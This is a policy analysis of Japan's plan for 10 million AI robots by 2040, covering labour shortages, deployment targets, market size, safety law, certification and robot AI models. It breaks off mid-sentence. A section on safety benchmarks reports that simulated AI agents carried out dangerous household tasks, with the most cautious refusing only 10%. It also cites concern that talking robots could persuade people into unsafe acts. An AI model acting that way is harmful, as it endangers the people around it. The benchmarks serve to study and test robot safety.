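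A separate estimate of the saving is much smaller, falling between the first two rows of the table. Economists at the Daiwa Institute of Research calculated in *AI 活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* (2026) that generative AI would add 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next ten years, and that physical AI would raise this to 0.9 points. The extra 0.4 points a year come to about 4% over ten years, equivalent to the labour of about 2.7 million people at today's employment level. Daiwa expects physical AI to replace human labour mainly in carrying, cleaning and packing.

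Robots also need technicians. If one could look after 20 robots, 10 million robots would require 500,000 technicians. METI already expects people with these skills to be the scarcest group in 2040, and says faster progress in AI and robots could raise demand for them further. The labour saved is the work that robots do minus the work of installing, supervising and repairing them.

A saving of 2 to 5 million workers would still be large beside METI's projected shortage of 2.6 million field workers, even though METI already allowed for some automation in that figure. It is less certain that the savings would come in the jobs that are short of workers. For health-care support workers and similar jobs, METI expects AI and robots to take over only 1% to 2% of working time, or about 16% with faster progress, because the work depends on listening, reading people's reactions and taking responsibility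 for their safety. Robots could therefore save millions of workers' time in warehouses and factories while care homes remain almost as short of staff.

Signs that robots are easing the labour shortage would be fewer staff hours per care-home resident or per tonne of freight, at the same quality of service, and falling vacancy ratios in the jobs where robots have spread. The number of robots deployed is a poor measure, because an idle robot adds as much to the total as a busy one.

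### What happened when factories bought robots

Japan's decades of experience with industrial robots complicate the idea that robots simply fill labour gaps. *Robots and Employment* (2024), by Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito, covers that experience from 1978 to 2017.

The three economists used changes in robot prices, because simply comparing factories with and without robots would be misleading. A growing company may buy robots and hire people at the same time, and a company may buy robots because it can't find workers. Their records of robot shipments gave quantities and values by the buyer's industry and the robot's task. Prices fell at different speeds for different tasks, and industries need different mixes of tasks. Car makers do a lot of welding, for example, while electrical machinery makers do more assembly, so a fall in the price of welding robots gave car makers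 a stronger reason to buy, whatever their hiring plans.

Economists found that where robots became cheaper in Japan, companies installed more of them and employment rose, both across industries and across local labour markets. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had found the opposite in the United States, where employment was lower in areas more exposed to robots.

The Japanese result is reassuring for people who fear losing their jobs, but it weakens the case for robots as a cure for shortages. If cheaper robots help a factory sell more and hire more, the factory competes harder for scarce workers. Exporters could expand because they had customers abroad. A care home has a fixed number of residents, so a robot that saves time is more likely to reduce the need for staff. The study also covers fixed machines with narrow tasks, in a period when Japan had more people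 of working age. It is good evidence that robots and workers can increase together, but much weaker evidence about what multi-purpose robots will do when the workforce is shrinking.

### Higher pay, immigration, longer careers and new jobs for clerks

Critics of the shortage argument can point out that many of the vacant jobs are bad. According to 日本時事新聞, labour inspectors found illegal overtime at 54.7% of the transport businesses they inspected, and 19.9% of care workers quit within half a year. Some vacancies also exist only at low wages. In October 2025, openings fell 1.8% in a month as companies limited hiring before minimum-wage rises, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Job Availability Ratio Slides to 1.18 in Oct* (2025).

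With unemployment at 2.4% across the economy, a care home that raises pay mostly takes workers from another employer. But clerks outnumber clerical vacancies three to one, so better pay could draw some of them into care or building. METI says that pay in essential services, where it plans to use robots, will catch up with other industries. Yet in its own figures, hourly pay in those services falls from 94% of the average in 2021 to 92% in 2040. Higher pay would also give employers a stronger reason to buy robots, so raising pay and adopting robots can work together.

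Immigration is already helping to ease the shortage. Japan had 3.84 million foreign residents at the 2025 census, 1.09 million more than five years earlier, and their number grew by 257,000 in the year to March 2026. In its *2040年に向けたシナリオ集* (2025), METI accepted that the number of foreign workers could grow several-fold, but argued that this would not change the make-up of the population much, because rising living standards in Asian cities would make low-paid work in Japan less attractive.

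Another 257,000 foreign residents a year would add 3.6 million people by 2040, more than METI's entire shortage of field workers, even if not all of them worked. But METI's supply figure already includes foreign workers, so only immigration above the expected level would reduce the shortage. The government could raise immigration above that level through policy, although it can't control how attractive Japan will be compared with other destinations.

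Older people could also work longer. In September 2026, 9.43 million people aged 65 or over had jobs, 26% of the age group, after 22 years of increases (FNNプライムオンライン's *65歳以上の人口29.6％で過去最高* (2026)). Raising that share to about 33% would add 2.6 million workers. METI, however, says participation by women and older people is close to its limit. This is plausible for people under 65, since 80.5% of those aged 15 to 64 were already employed in July, according to the Labour Force Survey.

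The limit is less obvious for older people, because their participation was still rising in 2026. METI notes that if people stay healthy enough to work until 74, the ratio of dependants to the rest of the population will remain flat until 2040. But the number of people aged 65 to 74, the group most able to help, fell by about 464,000 in the year to March 2026, while the number aged 75 or over rose by 479,000. Many of the vacant jobs are also physically hard, which is a reason to use robots to help older workers stay in them for longer.

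METI expects more surplus clerks than missing field workers, and it plans to retrain people and set up a system that matches them to jobs by skill. Distance and education make it harder to move clerks into field work than the totals suggest. METI expects a surplus of 1.93 million workers, mostly clerks, in Tokyo and its three neighbouring prefectures, but shortages of 530,000 in Tohoku, the north-east of the main island, and 410,000 in Hokkaido. It also expects 760,000 too many arts graduates in 2040 and 910,000 too few people from technical high schools. A clerk in Tokyo might have to retrain, move several hundred kilometres and take a pay cut to fill a production job in Tohoku. The factory there can buy a robot instead, but it still needs someone nearby to install and repair it, and METI expects a shortage of professionals, including those with robot skills, in most regions.

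## The plan for 10 million robots in 18 fields

The government wants about 10 million AI robots working in Japan by 2040. It first has to break a deadlock in which makers wait for demand while customers wait for lower prices. In the strategy, officials call this a vicious circle and partly blame it for the disappointing results of earlier robot plans.

If a production line costs 10 billion yen, it adds 10 million yen to the cost of each robot when the maker sells 1,000, but only 100,000 yen when it sells 100,000. A warehouse operator that wants twenty robots can't lower the price by itself, so it sensibly waits, and so does every other operator.

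Mass production would make robots cheaper for logistics companies, care homes and hotels, but it would not remove the other risks that lead them to put off buying robots. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's roadmap, the annex to the strategy, 52 logistics companies went bankrupt in 2025 for lack of workers, the second-highest number of any industry. Logistics companies need help, but many are small, their volume of goods rises and falls, and a client that changes its distribution can leave them with equipment they no longer need. The state fixes care homes' fees, so they can't charge more to pay for a robot. Hotels earn little and often don't know what it will cost to connect a robot to their lifts and booking systems.

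### How the government plans to create demand

The type of support depends on a robot's stage of development. During trials, the government plans to subsidise robots to collect data, evaluate the results and improve the AI models. It is looking for "teaching customers", companies that work with a maker from development to full use. Trials alone will not be enough, however, because few of those run under the earlier strategies led to mass production.

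For full deployment, the government wants large buyers to commit to repeated purchases, and it promises to reduce their risk in return. This could be the most important of the demand measures, because a maker can use a signed order for 5,000 robots to get a bank loan. But the strategy gives no details of how the state would share the risk. The state could, for example, guarantee a resale price or cover part of the loss if the robots perform badly. A resale guarantee would encourage early orders, but it could leave taxpayers with thousands of outdated robots if the technology improves quickly.

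Some existing support works against the plan. Retail subsidies are open only to small and medium-sized companies, which excludes the big chains that could place big orders. Customers usually pay a monthly fee for security robots, but most subsidies cover the initial purchase. Officials acknowledge both problems in the roadmap and promise to look at support for monthly services. They also note that security companies face demands to use expensive Japanese-made robots on economic security grounds. These demands help Japanese makers keep the home market but make it harder to reach 10 million robots.

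The third measure is steady public orders for robots for disaster response, construction, defence and research. Fire services are to test robots, and those that prove safe and effective will go into model projects and then to fire stations. The Self-Defense Forces will try out robots and report to the developers, and the government will consider larger military purchases.

These orders may be too small to bring prices down much. Officials concede in the roadmap that demand for disaster robots comes mainly from fire services, the police and the military, and they suggest that public bodies share robots to save money, which would reduce orders. A robot that can survive heat, water and rubble also has little in common with one that puts drinks on a shelf, although the two may share motors and sensors.

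Construction looks more promising, because public bodies commission a lot of the work and could ask contractors to use robots. But officials first have to adapt their inspection rules and cost standards for public works to allow for robots. The robots must also cost less than the labour they replace, as Ishida, a member of METI's expert panel, said at a meeting in February.

### The published targets

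The first roadmap, from March, contained no robot numbers. The version of 27 May has six targets for 2040 and five for 2030:

| Field | 2030 | 2040 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (many products in small batches) | 160,000 | 2,210,000 | 30% |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1,600,000 | 35% |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 | 36% |
| Care | None | 700,000 | – |
| Civil engineering and building, combined | 30,000 | 620,000 | 35% |
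| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 | 39% |
| **Total** | **347,000** | **6,850,000** | **33%, without care** |
| Shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, hotels, farming, forestry, waste, disaster response, police, defence | None | None | – |
| Food service and food manufacturing, medical care | None | None | – |

The six targets add up to 6.85 million robots, about 3.15 million short of the official total. They cover seven of the 18 fields, because civil engineering and building are separate fields but share a target. The other 11 have no numerical target, even though the Cabinet Secretariat promises in its one-page summary of the policy to reach 10 million by meeting a target in each field.

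Officials may have unpublished estimates for the rest. The May roadmap has no pages for food and medical care, only a note that they will follow. If these two fields alone had to fill the gap, they would need over 40% more robots than manufacturing. This seems unlikely, at least for medical care, where the health ministry has promised only gradual progress.

Farming is the most surprising omission. In the ministries' January survey of robot needs, the agriculture ministry expects the number of core farmers to fall from 1.16 million in 2023 to 300,000 within twenty years. The ministry sets its technology goals in working hours, which is arguably better than targeting a number of robots. For instance, it wants to cut the time for weeding and harvesting outdoor vegetables by 80%.

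Manufacturing, logistics and retail make up 78% of the 6.85 million robots in the published figures, while care accounts for about a tenth and food for none. TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country* put nursing homes and food factories at the centre of the expansion, which these figures don't support.

The targets are high relative to the number of workers, but not absurd. Japan has about 590,000 security guards, so the target of 190,000 security robots is about one for every three guards. The care target is one robot for every four care workers the health ministry expects Japan to need in 2040. The manufacturing target is two robots for every five production workers METI expects to be available, and it covers only factories that make many products in small batches.

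### What the numbers assume

According to a note in the roadmap, officials calculated the targets on the assumption that they can make full use of the necessary policy resources. They don't say how much money that means or how they arrived at each number. The targets are therefore closer to estimates of what is possible with enough support than to forecasts, and a ministry that misses its target could blame a lack of funding.

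The roadmap also leaves unclear which robots count toward the 10 million. Robots "introduced" by 2040 could mean those in use that year or all those delivered by then, including any already scrapped. "AI robot" is vague too. The strategy excludes drones, but the roadmap includes inspection drones, self-driving construction machines and machine tools with added AI. If officials count all of these, they can reach 10 million more easily, but many of the robots will be outside the market in which Japan wants a 30% share.

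Only about 5% of the published total is due by 2030. Reaching the rest by 2040 would take ten years of growth at about 33% a year. A new product that starts from almost nothing can grow that fast, but the rate is much harder to sustain once a field has hundreds of thousands of robots and needs people to install and repair them. If the fields with a 2030 target reached it two years late, they would have to grow by 43% a year to meet their 2040 targets.

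The 2030 figures are probably more reliable than the 2040 ones. They cover the six fields in which, according to the roadmap, companies have already begun to develop or introduce robots for at least one task. For 2040, officials had to guess how well robots will do jobs they can't do yet.

It also matters which fields have a numerical target. In January, according to 内閣官房's *第１回AIロボティクス戦略検討会議（令和8年1月21日開催）の概要* (2026), the government planned to make the ministries in charge of each industry responsible for drawing up and carrying out the roadmap. If a field has no target, its ministry's progress can't be measured against one. The government's growth strategy, quoted in 厚生労働省's *ヘルスケアAXの推進について* (2026), also ties support and changes in regulation to the roadmap and its targets. Fields without a target may therefore find it harder to argue for money.

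### Patrolling and carrying before finger work

Officials based the order of tasks on what robots can already do. Until 2030, they want robots to patrol and to move things. These jobs mainly need arms and legs, or wheels, and a robot can do them even if it is slow or a little clumsy. From about 2030, they want robots to take on work that needs fingers, such as pinching, kneading and fitting parts together. In this work, the objects vary in shape and position, exceptions are common, and both speed and quality matter.

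This order makes sense given the officials' view of the technology in May. AI robots were mostly limited to gripping and releasing things, often too slowly or not well enough. They used their fingertips mostly for jobs in which they could try again after a mistake. Wheeled robots were spreading on flat factory floors but had trouble planning routes outdoors, and legged robots could not yet walk reliably even in simple surroundings.

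The roadmap has eight priority tasks for the years to 2030. For each of them, officials want to start where companies are already introducing robots, remove the obstacles there, and then move on to harder places:

| Task | Where it starts | Examples of where it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection outdoors | Building sites, security patrols | Bridges, shipyards, farms, disaster sites |
| Inspection indoors | Security patrols | Hotels, greenhouses, care homes |
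| Transport outdoors | Construction sites | Farms, home delivery, forests |
| Transport indoors | Factories, warehouses | Hotels, greenhouses, care homes |
| Cleaning | Shops | Building sites, livestock sheds, care homes |
| Shipping and stacking on pallets | Warehouses | Factories, military depots |
| Handling | Boxes in warehouses, drinks in shops | Machine parts, crops, waste |
| Welding, painting and machining | Factories | Shipyards |

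Indoor transport shows how developers are meant to reuse work across fields. A robot that carries parts between machines in a factory needs a map, a safe way of driving around people and a link to the factory's other equipment. In a hotel, it must also use the lift and get past steps and guests. To serve meals in a care home, it must put a tray on a table next to a frail person who may move unexpectedly. Each new setting adds a few problems, but the developers can keep most of what they have already built. This is better than running 18 separate programmes, especially as Japan has a limited number of robot developers.

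The drawback is that the early tasks are often not the hardest to staff. In care, robots are to start by keeping records, serving and clearing meals, and cleaning rooms. Lifting, bathing and dressing people and helping them use the toilet come after 2030, which is probably why care has no target for that year. Care can reach its 2040 target of 700,000 robots only if robots become able to handle people safely or care homes buy a great many for cleaning and carrying.

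### One task in detail: picking in warehouses

Picking means taking the goods for an order from a shelf or pallet. In the roadmap, officials divide it by difficulty. Robots are now starting to pick whole boxes. The plan is for them to pick single items from a small range of products by around 2030, and from a large range later.

Even picking whole boxes is hard for a robot. It first has to find the right box, which may be on an untidy shelf among many others. Boxes come in many sizes, and today the robot often needs a different gripper for each, so it can't pick them continuously. If it picks from a fast conveyor, it also has to predict where the box will be when its arm arrives. Whenever the warehouse adds a product, someone has to teach the robot in detail how to handle it.

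Officials want warehouse robots that work fast despite disorder, grippers that fit many sizes or change automatically, and software that needs little or no teaching. These goals can conflict. A robot that examines a messy shelf more carefully will usually pick more slowly, and a gripper that fits every box may not hold any of them very well. Officials also want warehouses to record shelves, products and results in a standard form so that developers can use the data to improve their models.

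Single items are harder still, because they come in bags, tubes and blister packs as well as boxes, and some are fragile. Tasaka, a member of METI's expert panel, described picking mixed loads as a middle stage close to finger work, and pointed out that in logistics a robot also has to put things down neatly. The line between moving things and finger work is therefore less clear than the roadmap's two periods suggest. If picking single items turns out to be mostly finger work, some of the progress officials expect by 2030 will come later.

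Even a robot that picks well may not sell, because warehouses usually need several robots at once, links to their management software and a maintenance contract. Rules on fencing, charging and fire walls add to the cost. It would be a good sign if, by 2030, warehouses could add new products without calling in a technician. If robots still need a person beside them to deal with every unusual box, 1.6 million of them in logistics would save far less labour than the same number working unattended.

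### Robots at work in Japan today

The roadmap has no figure for AI robots in use now, so the growth it expects before 2030 can't be calculated. The January survey gives a rough idea of the starting point. Warehouses use driverless carts that can make decisions only about transport. Delivery robots mostly follow fixed routes while a person controls or watches them remotely, and the larger, faster models that companies use abroad are still in trials in Japan. In care homes, adoption rates range from 0.5% to 30% depending on the type of device, and many of these devices are not robots in the strategy's sense.

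In 2026 there are some signs that robots are moving from trials to paid work. Particle.news' *Japan Sets 2040 Physical AI Goal as Robots Move Into Paid Work*, a news aggregator's summary, cites investors who see this shift in manufacturing, logistics and building management. The paying customers look at how long the robots run and how rarely a person has to step in. Those are good measures, and paid use is much stronger evidence of demand than a subsidised trial. But investors have an interest in good news, and the summary doesn't include any robot counts.

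Japan produced about 207,000 robots in 2025. At that rate, making the 347,000 robots planned for 2030 would take about 20 months, which seems manageable, but making 10 million would take 48 years.

### What home sales could add to the 20 trillion yen

The two main targets measure different things. The 10 million is a number of robots that Japan builds up over many years, while the 20 trillion yen is most naturally a figure for sales in the single year 2040. To compare them, one has to estimate how many robots Japanese customers would buy in that year and at what price. The roadmap gives neither prices nor lifetimes, so the following calculation rests on assumptions:

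- Japan has 10 million robots in use in 2040, and the number has grown by 33% a year since 2030, as in the published targets.
- A robot lasts eight years.
- Japanese makers win 70% of sales at home, about the same as their world share in industrial robots.
- The world market is worth 60 trillion yen in 2040, as the government expects.

At that growth rate, Japan would add 2.5 million robots in 2040 and replace about 0.3 million old ones. Customers would therefore buy about 2.8 million robots in one year, more than 13 times Japan's entire robot production in 2025. What this is worth depends mostly on the price:

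| Average price | Home market | Japanese makers' home sales | Exports needed for 20 trillion yen | Share of the foreign market needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million yen | 4.2 trillion yen | 2.9 trillion yen | 17.1 trillion yen | 31% |
| 3 million yen | 8.3 trillion yen | 5.8 trillion yen | 14.2 trillion yen | 27% |
| 6 million yen | 16.7 trillion yen | 11.7 trillion yen | 8.3 trillion yen | 19% |

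The highest price equals the 40,000 dollars that METI's note to the McKinsey forecast gives for robots in Europe and North America. At that price the target looks fairly easy to reach, but the result doesn't fit the government's other figures. Japan alone would make up 28% of the world market, although McKinsey's regional split doesn't list Japan. Either Japanese customers will pay much less per robot, or they will buy fewer than 2.8 million, or the world market will be larger than 60 trillion yen.

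The middle row is more plausible, because many of the robots would be simple machines that clean, carry or patrol. Even complete success at home would then bring in less than a third of the 20 trillion yen sales target, and Japan would have to export robots worth about 14 trillion yen. If Chinese customers bought only Chinese robots, Japanese makers would need 65% of the market outside China and Japan.

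Several of the assumptions are generous. The home market in the middle row would shrink from 8.3 to 5.7 trillion yen if Japan reached only the 6.85 million robots in the published targets, and by about as much if the number of robots rose by the same amount each year instead of accelerating. A 70% share for Japanese makers is also far from certain, since imported robots also count towards the deployment target. But the table leaves out repairs, software and installation, which could add a good deal if the government counts them.

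Whether anyone will buy the robots also depends on their price. A robot that costs 6 million yen and lasts eight years costs 750,000 yen a year, before installation and repairs. If it saves 16% of one person's working time, which is METI's basic estimate for people who carry goods, it saves 240 hours a year. Each hour saved then costs over 3,100 yen, equivalent to a yearly salary of about 4.7 million yen. At a price of 3 million yen, the cost falls to about 1,560 yen per hour, or about 520 yen if the robot does 48% of the work. Cheap and capable robots are therefore the best way to reach 10 million, but lower prices also mean that each sale in Japan adds less to the 20 trillion yen.

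Makers also have to plan for the years after 2040. If the number of robots in Japan levelled off at 10 million, customers would buy only replacements, about 1.25 million a year, and sales would eventually fall to less than half their 2040 level. A company that built factories for the boom in Japan would need export customers by then or be left with capacity it couldn't use. Orders from abroad in the early 2030s would therefore be a better sign for the 30% target than a fast rise in the number of robots in Japan.

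## Safety rules for robots that work among people

Many of the robots in the roadmap would work beside people in shops, care homes and warehouses, but Japanese safety law is still largely written for strong robots that stand behind fences. To sell robots for these places, makers have to show that the robots are safe without a fence. This is harder for a robot that has learned its movements than for one that repeats preset movements.

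### Why a learned robot is harder to certify

An engineer can review a programmed welding arm's stored positions, measure its speed and reach, and place a fence beyond that reach, because the arm repeats the same movements. The movements of a robot controlled by a learned model depend on its camera images, so nobody can list them all in advance. An odd shadow or an unfamiliar cup may lead to a movement that never occurred in testing. An update can also change how the robot behaves in situations it used to handle well, even if the developers only meant to improve something else.

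Both conventional software and learned systems have bugs, as Yutaka Oiwa (2026) of the research institute AIST noted in *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全*. Nobody built the logic of a learned system by hand, so it works for a different reason and its bugs are different in kind, with no faulty line of code for an inspector to find.

Testing alone is a slow way to prove safety. The safety functions of factory robots commonly have to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's learned behaviour meets that level, a maker would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running eight hours a day could do this in about a year, but ten robots would take about a century. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after every major update.

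Makers can avoid part of the problem by putting a separate, conventional safety system around the model. Scanners and force sensors stop the robot when someone comes too close or it pushes too hard, whatever movement the model has generated. Inspectors can certify this system once, and developers can then update the model without changing the safety system. This prevents many collisions, but the system can't detect when the robot is about to put a metal bowl in a microwave or give a resident someone else's pills.

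### The legal obstacles

| Obstacle | Responsible | Proposal | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences for industrial robots above 80 watts | Health ministry, which also covers labour | Duties that depend on the machine and its surroundings | Interim report in June, no date for AI robots |
| Fire risk when robots charge unattended | Fire and Disaster Management Agency | Guidance based on actual cases | Planned in May, no date |
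| Fire compartments in warehouses | Land and transport ministry, with the fire agency | Standard designs and performance tests | Planned in May, no date |
| Unclear liability | METI, Justice Ministry, Consumer Affairs Agency and the ministry for each field | Guidelines on who is responsible, stored robot logs | METI study group had met four times by March |
| Walking robots on pavements | National Police Agency, land and transport ministry | Clear permit rules for trials | Decision due by the end of 2026 |

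If an industrial robot could endanger workers, the employer must keep them away from it with a fence, an enclosure or something similar, unless none of its motors is rated above 80 watts. Lifting a 30-kilogram box at 30 centimetres a second already takes about 88 watts before any losses. The fence rule comes up in 15 of the 16 fields that have pages in the roadmap, all except defence. Since 2013 the health ministry has let employers do without a fence if a risk assessment shows that the robot poses no danger, and collaborative arms already work next to people under this exemption. But such an assessment is much harder to write for a robot whose possible movements nobody can list.

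In June 2025 the Cabinet told the ministry to set up an expert group on machines that run without an operator on board. The group began work in November. Its interim report of 29 June 2026 proposed the strictest measures for places where people and machines share a space. An employer could avoid some of these by keeping people out of a fixed area. To drop all the other measures, it would need an outside assessor to confirm that the barrier is reliable enough.

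The group doesn't accept a zone that moves with the machine, such as five metres on every side. A robot in a busy hotel corridor would therefore fall under the stricter rules, even if it kept its distance from people. The group also wants each remote operator to control only one machine at a time. One person may watch several autonomous robots, but before taking control of one that is stuck, they must hand the others to a colleague or stop them safely. If robots often need help, this will use up much of the labour they are meant to save.

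The experts heard from organisations that deal with construction machines, cranes, port equipment, forklifts, and farm and forestry machines, but not from makers of humanoids or care robots. They left AI robots for later, noting that the law has no specific rules for some of the new machines yet. This delay is hard to reconcile with the roadmap, in which officials treat the fence rule as an obstacle almost everywhere. The ministry could easily help companies by stating which AI robots count as industrial robots. For now, working teams are to examine machines type by type, and the ministry will change laws or guidelines "as needed".

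The fire rules are a smaller problem, but they affect the warehouses and factories that are supposed to buy robots first. Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire while robots charge unattended overnight, and officials have not yet settled how national fire law and local ordinances apply to this. In June the Regulatory Reform Council asked for a review of how fire and building law treats batteries in data centres, but none of the 55 items on its list is about charging robots.

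Large warehouses also have fire compartments, areas that walls and shutters close off to stop a fire from spreading. A robot or conveyor in an opening may block the shutter as it comes down. Officials want transport robots that clear the opening when a detector goes off, and conveyors that coordinate with the shutters. This looks like ordinary engineering, and with a standard design, each warehouse would not have to negotiate its own solution.

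A company testing a walking robot on a pavement must currently rope off a separate area for it, so it cannot learn how the robot copes with pedestrians. The council asked for clear permit rules within the year, and the Cabinet adopted its regulatory reform plan three weeks later, on 21 July.

### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

If a care robot knocks over a resident a week after an update, the cause could be the robot's hardware, the AI model, the way a systems integrator set it up or the care home's decision to use it in a crowded room. Under Japan's Product Liability Act, the resident would have to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was negligent. But the Act covers only physical goods, and the defect must have existed at delivery. If a later update caused the accident, the resident might have to prove negligence instead, with little chance of finding out what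 happened inside the model.

In the roadmap, officials raise the issue of liability in shipbuilding, hotels and care. For shipyards, they want systems that store the AI's decisions and sensor readings so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. These records would help establish the cause, but not who should pay for the damage. For care homes, they promise to set out who is responsible for what and procedures for assessing risk. Hotels need to know whom a guest should approach if a robot damages a suitcase.

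METI has a study group on civil liability for AI. The March issue of *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (Ishikawa, Hattori and Yamazaki, 2026) covers the group's fourth meeting. Guidelines from such a group can help courts and insurers interpret existing law, but they can't extend the Product Liability Act to software. The European Union has extended its own product liability rules to software, through a directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

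Japan's federation of construction contractors told the health ministry's experts that its members test unmanned machines only where nobody can enter, because it was unclear who is responsible if a machine moves unexpectedly. That is sensible, but such tests produce no evidence about how the machines behave among people.

### Certification and the security label

The government's main response to these problems is the certification scheme it promised in May. According to the strategy, the scheme should rest on advanced testing and cover privacy and security as well as physical safety. Officials also want makers to use a common format for the safety argument, a document that explains why a robot is safe and gives evidence for each step of the reasoning. A maker building a new robot could then reuse the part about an arm or sensor that has already been approved.

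The planned link to subsidies would give companies a reason to buy certified robots without a new law. A warehouse operator could still buy an uncertified robot, but only at full price. For a small company choosing between two similar robots, the subsidy would often decide the purchase. If the subsidies start before the certificates are ready, officials will have to either waive the condition or withhold the money. They have not named a start date or a certifying body.

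Officials name three organisations as partners on safety and security: Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2024; the Japan Robot Association; and the Robot Revolution & Industrial IoT Initiative, an industry body. AISI's robotics group meets jointly with a group from the Initiative. The AISI group's leader, Yoshihiro Nakabo, argued in *ロボティクスSWG活動報告* (中坊, 2026) that AI adds new risks to the familiar one of collision. A robot that talks can upset people with inappropriate remarks or persuade them to do something unsafe, and the usual tests of its safety functions will not reveal this.

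In another talk, *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (2026), Nakabo described AISI as the public body for guidelines and certification. The joint group includes Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi, Panasonic and a certification organisation. The manufacturers know the machines, but they would also benefit from rules that suit their own products. AISI published the first version of the group's guide to evaluating AI robots on 23 July. The guide is a useful step, but it covers what evaluators should look at and does not yet give them a test that a robot can pass or fail.

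For security, officials suggest using or extending JC-STAR, Japan's label for devices that connect to the internet. Makers declare for themselves that they meet the lower two of its four levels, while the upper two require an outside evaluation. Security matters more for a robot than for a camera, since someone who takes over a robot can hurt people with it. A hospital could infer from the label that a robot is harder to hack, but not that it will avoid bumping into patients.

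Updates will be the hardest part of the scheme. Security companies have already raised this problem over JIS B 8445, the Japanese version of the international safety standard for personal care robots. If the standard became compulsory for patrol robots, each version would need a new certificate, which would also raise the price of each robot, according to METI's slides from April. Officials promise to avoid double regulation but haven't said how certification would work for a model that changes every month.

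### International standards and robots that can fall over

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the whole installation, including its tools and surroundings. The revision added rules, previously in a separate document, for robots that share a space with people. A robot may, for example, slow down and stop as someone approaches, or limit its force so that contact does not injure anyone.

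These methods work because a fixed arm is usually safe once it stops. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 25 kilometres an hour. Designers can make a humanoid kneel or sit before it switches off, but this takes time and space, and may not work if a leg motor has failed.

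In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until such a standard is in force, makers have to show that each humanoid is safe largely from scratch. This is easier for wheeled bases with arms if they are stable when they stop, which is a good reason to use them first.

Japan is designing its scheme while the international rules are still changing. Construction equipment makers told the health ministry's experts that ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard that more specific standards build on, is being revised, and that updating the standards for particular machines will take several years. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies in full from January 2027. It requires an outside assessment if a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, which gives makers another reason to keep that function separate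 from the model.

### Can the robots recognise danger?

A separate safety system can't judge whether a task is a bad idea, so the AI model has to. A fair test of this judgment must show the danger in the scene instead of stating it in the instruction, and must assess what the model does as well as what it says. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) sets out these two conditions and finds that earlier tests usually met only one. Some required a written answer about a picture, while others let the model act but named the harm in the instruction.

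SafeAgentBench, a test from 2024, belongs to the second group. It gave AI agents 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them dangerous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Current language models would probably do better than the older ones behind those agents, but the test was also fairly easy, since the agents could have spotted the danger from the words alone.

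*HazardArena* (2026) separates poor judgement from clumsiness by pairing safe and dangerous scenes that have the same layout and require the same movements. Putting a fork in a drawer and pushing it into a socket would be such a pair. A robot that manages the first and goes ahead with the second has the skill but has missed the danger. If it fails at both, it may look safe only because it lacks the skill. The paper also tests two remedies: a second model that checks the task before the robot acts, and extra training on examples of refusal. However, the checking model could only allow or block a whole task, while a good carer would often find a safer way to do it.

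*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which focuses more on physical safety, tested eight vision-language-action models in scenes ranging from fixed clutter to work close to human hands, and two other models on dangerous instructions. It found a tension between generalisation and safety. This is a particular problem for multi-purpose robots, because buyers want them for their ability to cope with new situations.

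All of these tests took place in simulation or covered a limited set of dangers, so a good score would not be enough for a certificate. Participants in an August workshop on physical AI quality noted that nobody has yet drawn up an agreed list of hazards for robots in homes, kitchens and care. Some hazards are easy to miss, such as the sharp edges of a plate the robot has just broken. Tests also tend to check one task at a time, and a robot can complete a task unsafely. The participants advised first working out the conditions in which a robot can be safe, then building it only for those conditions. This fits the government's plan to start with patrols and carrying, but early certificates would then cover rather narrow uses of "multi-purpose" robots.

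### Do strict rules help Japanese makers or delay them?

In the strategy, officials list safety-minded design among Japan's strengths and expect it to matter more as robots leave the factory. This is plausible, because a care home where a robot has injured a resident is unlikely to choose its next one on price alone, and a manufacturer with decades of experience in safe machinery should need fewer attempts to pass a demanding test. Japanese safety certificates could also help exports if other countries accepted them.

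Japan was early with both ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, and certificates under it, yet its companies still fell behind in service robots, where customers mostly wanted machines that were cheap and easy to use. The first product certified under the standard, in 2014, was a Panasonic bed that converts into a wheelchair. Foreign makers can also get certified, and a large one can do so at a lower cost per robot. If each version cost 20 million yen to certify and a maker released four a year, certification would cost 80,000 yen per robot for a company that sells 1,000 a year, but 800 yen for one that sells 100,000.

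Delay reduces sales and also limits the data from working robots, which the government wants to use to improve the models. Japan's association for mechanised construction warned the health ministry's experts that excessive requirements could raise costs and hold back development. Delay also keeps people in dangerous jobs. About 30 security guards die at work each year, according to METI, and the accident rate in forestry is about ten times the average for all industries. An imperfect robot that keeps people away from traffic or falling trees may well save lives, which is a good reason to approve robots for such jobs before approving them for use in bedrooms.

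In June, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council proposed a sensible middle course, with rules that set the required result instead of the design and are stricter where the risk is higher. The present uncertainty is probably worse for makers than strict rules would be, because they can't design for a rule that doesn't exist yet. The clearest sign of progress would be a certificate that stays valid when a maker updates the AI model, as long as the separate safety system stays the same and the new version passes a standard set of hazard tests. If companies in 2028 still have to certify every version from scratch, they will either update their robots less often or do most of their learning abroad.

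## AI models for robots and the data to train them

A robot depends on its AI model to do its work, although a separate safety system can stop it. American and Chinese companies lead in these models and are also ahead in computing power and recorded robot movements. The Japanese government thinks Japan can still catch up because it expects data from Japanese workplaces to matter more than scale. Reaching the 30% target depends a good deal on whether that is true.

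### From camera image to movement

A robot foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on data from many robots and tasks and then adapt to particular jobs. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). If a carer tells a robot to put the cup on the tray, a typical VLA turns the request into movement like this:

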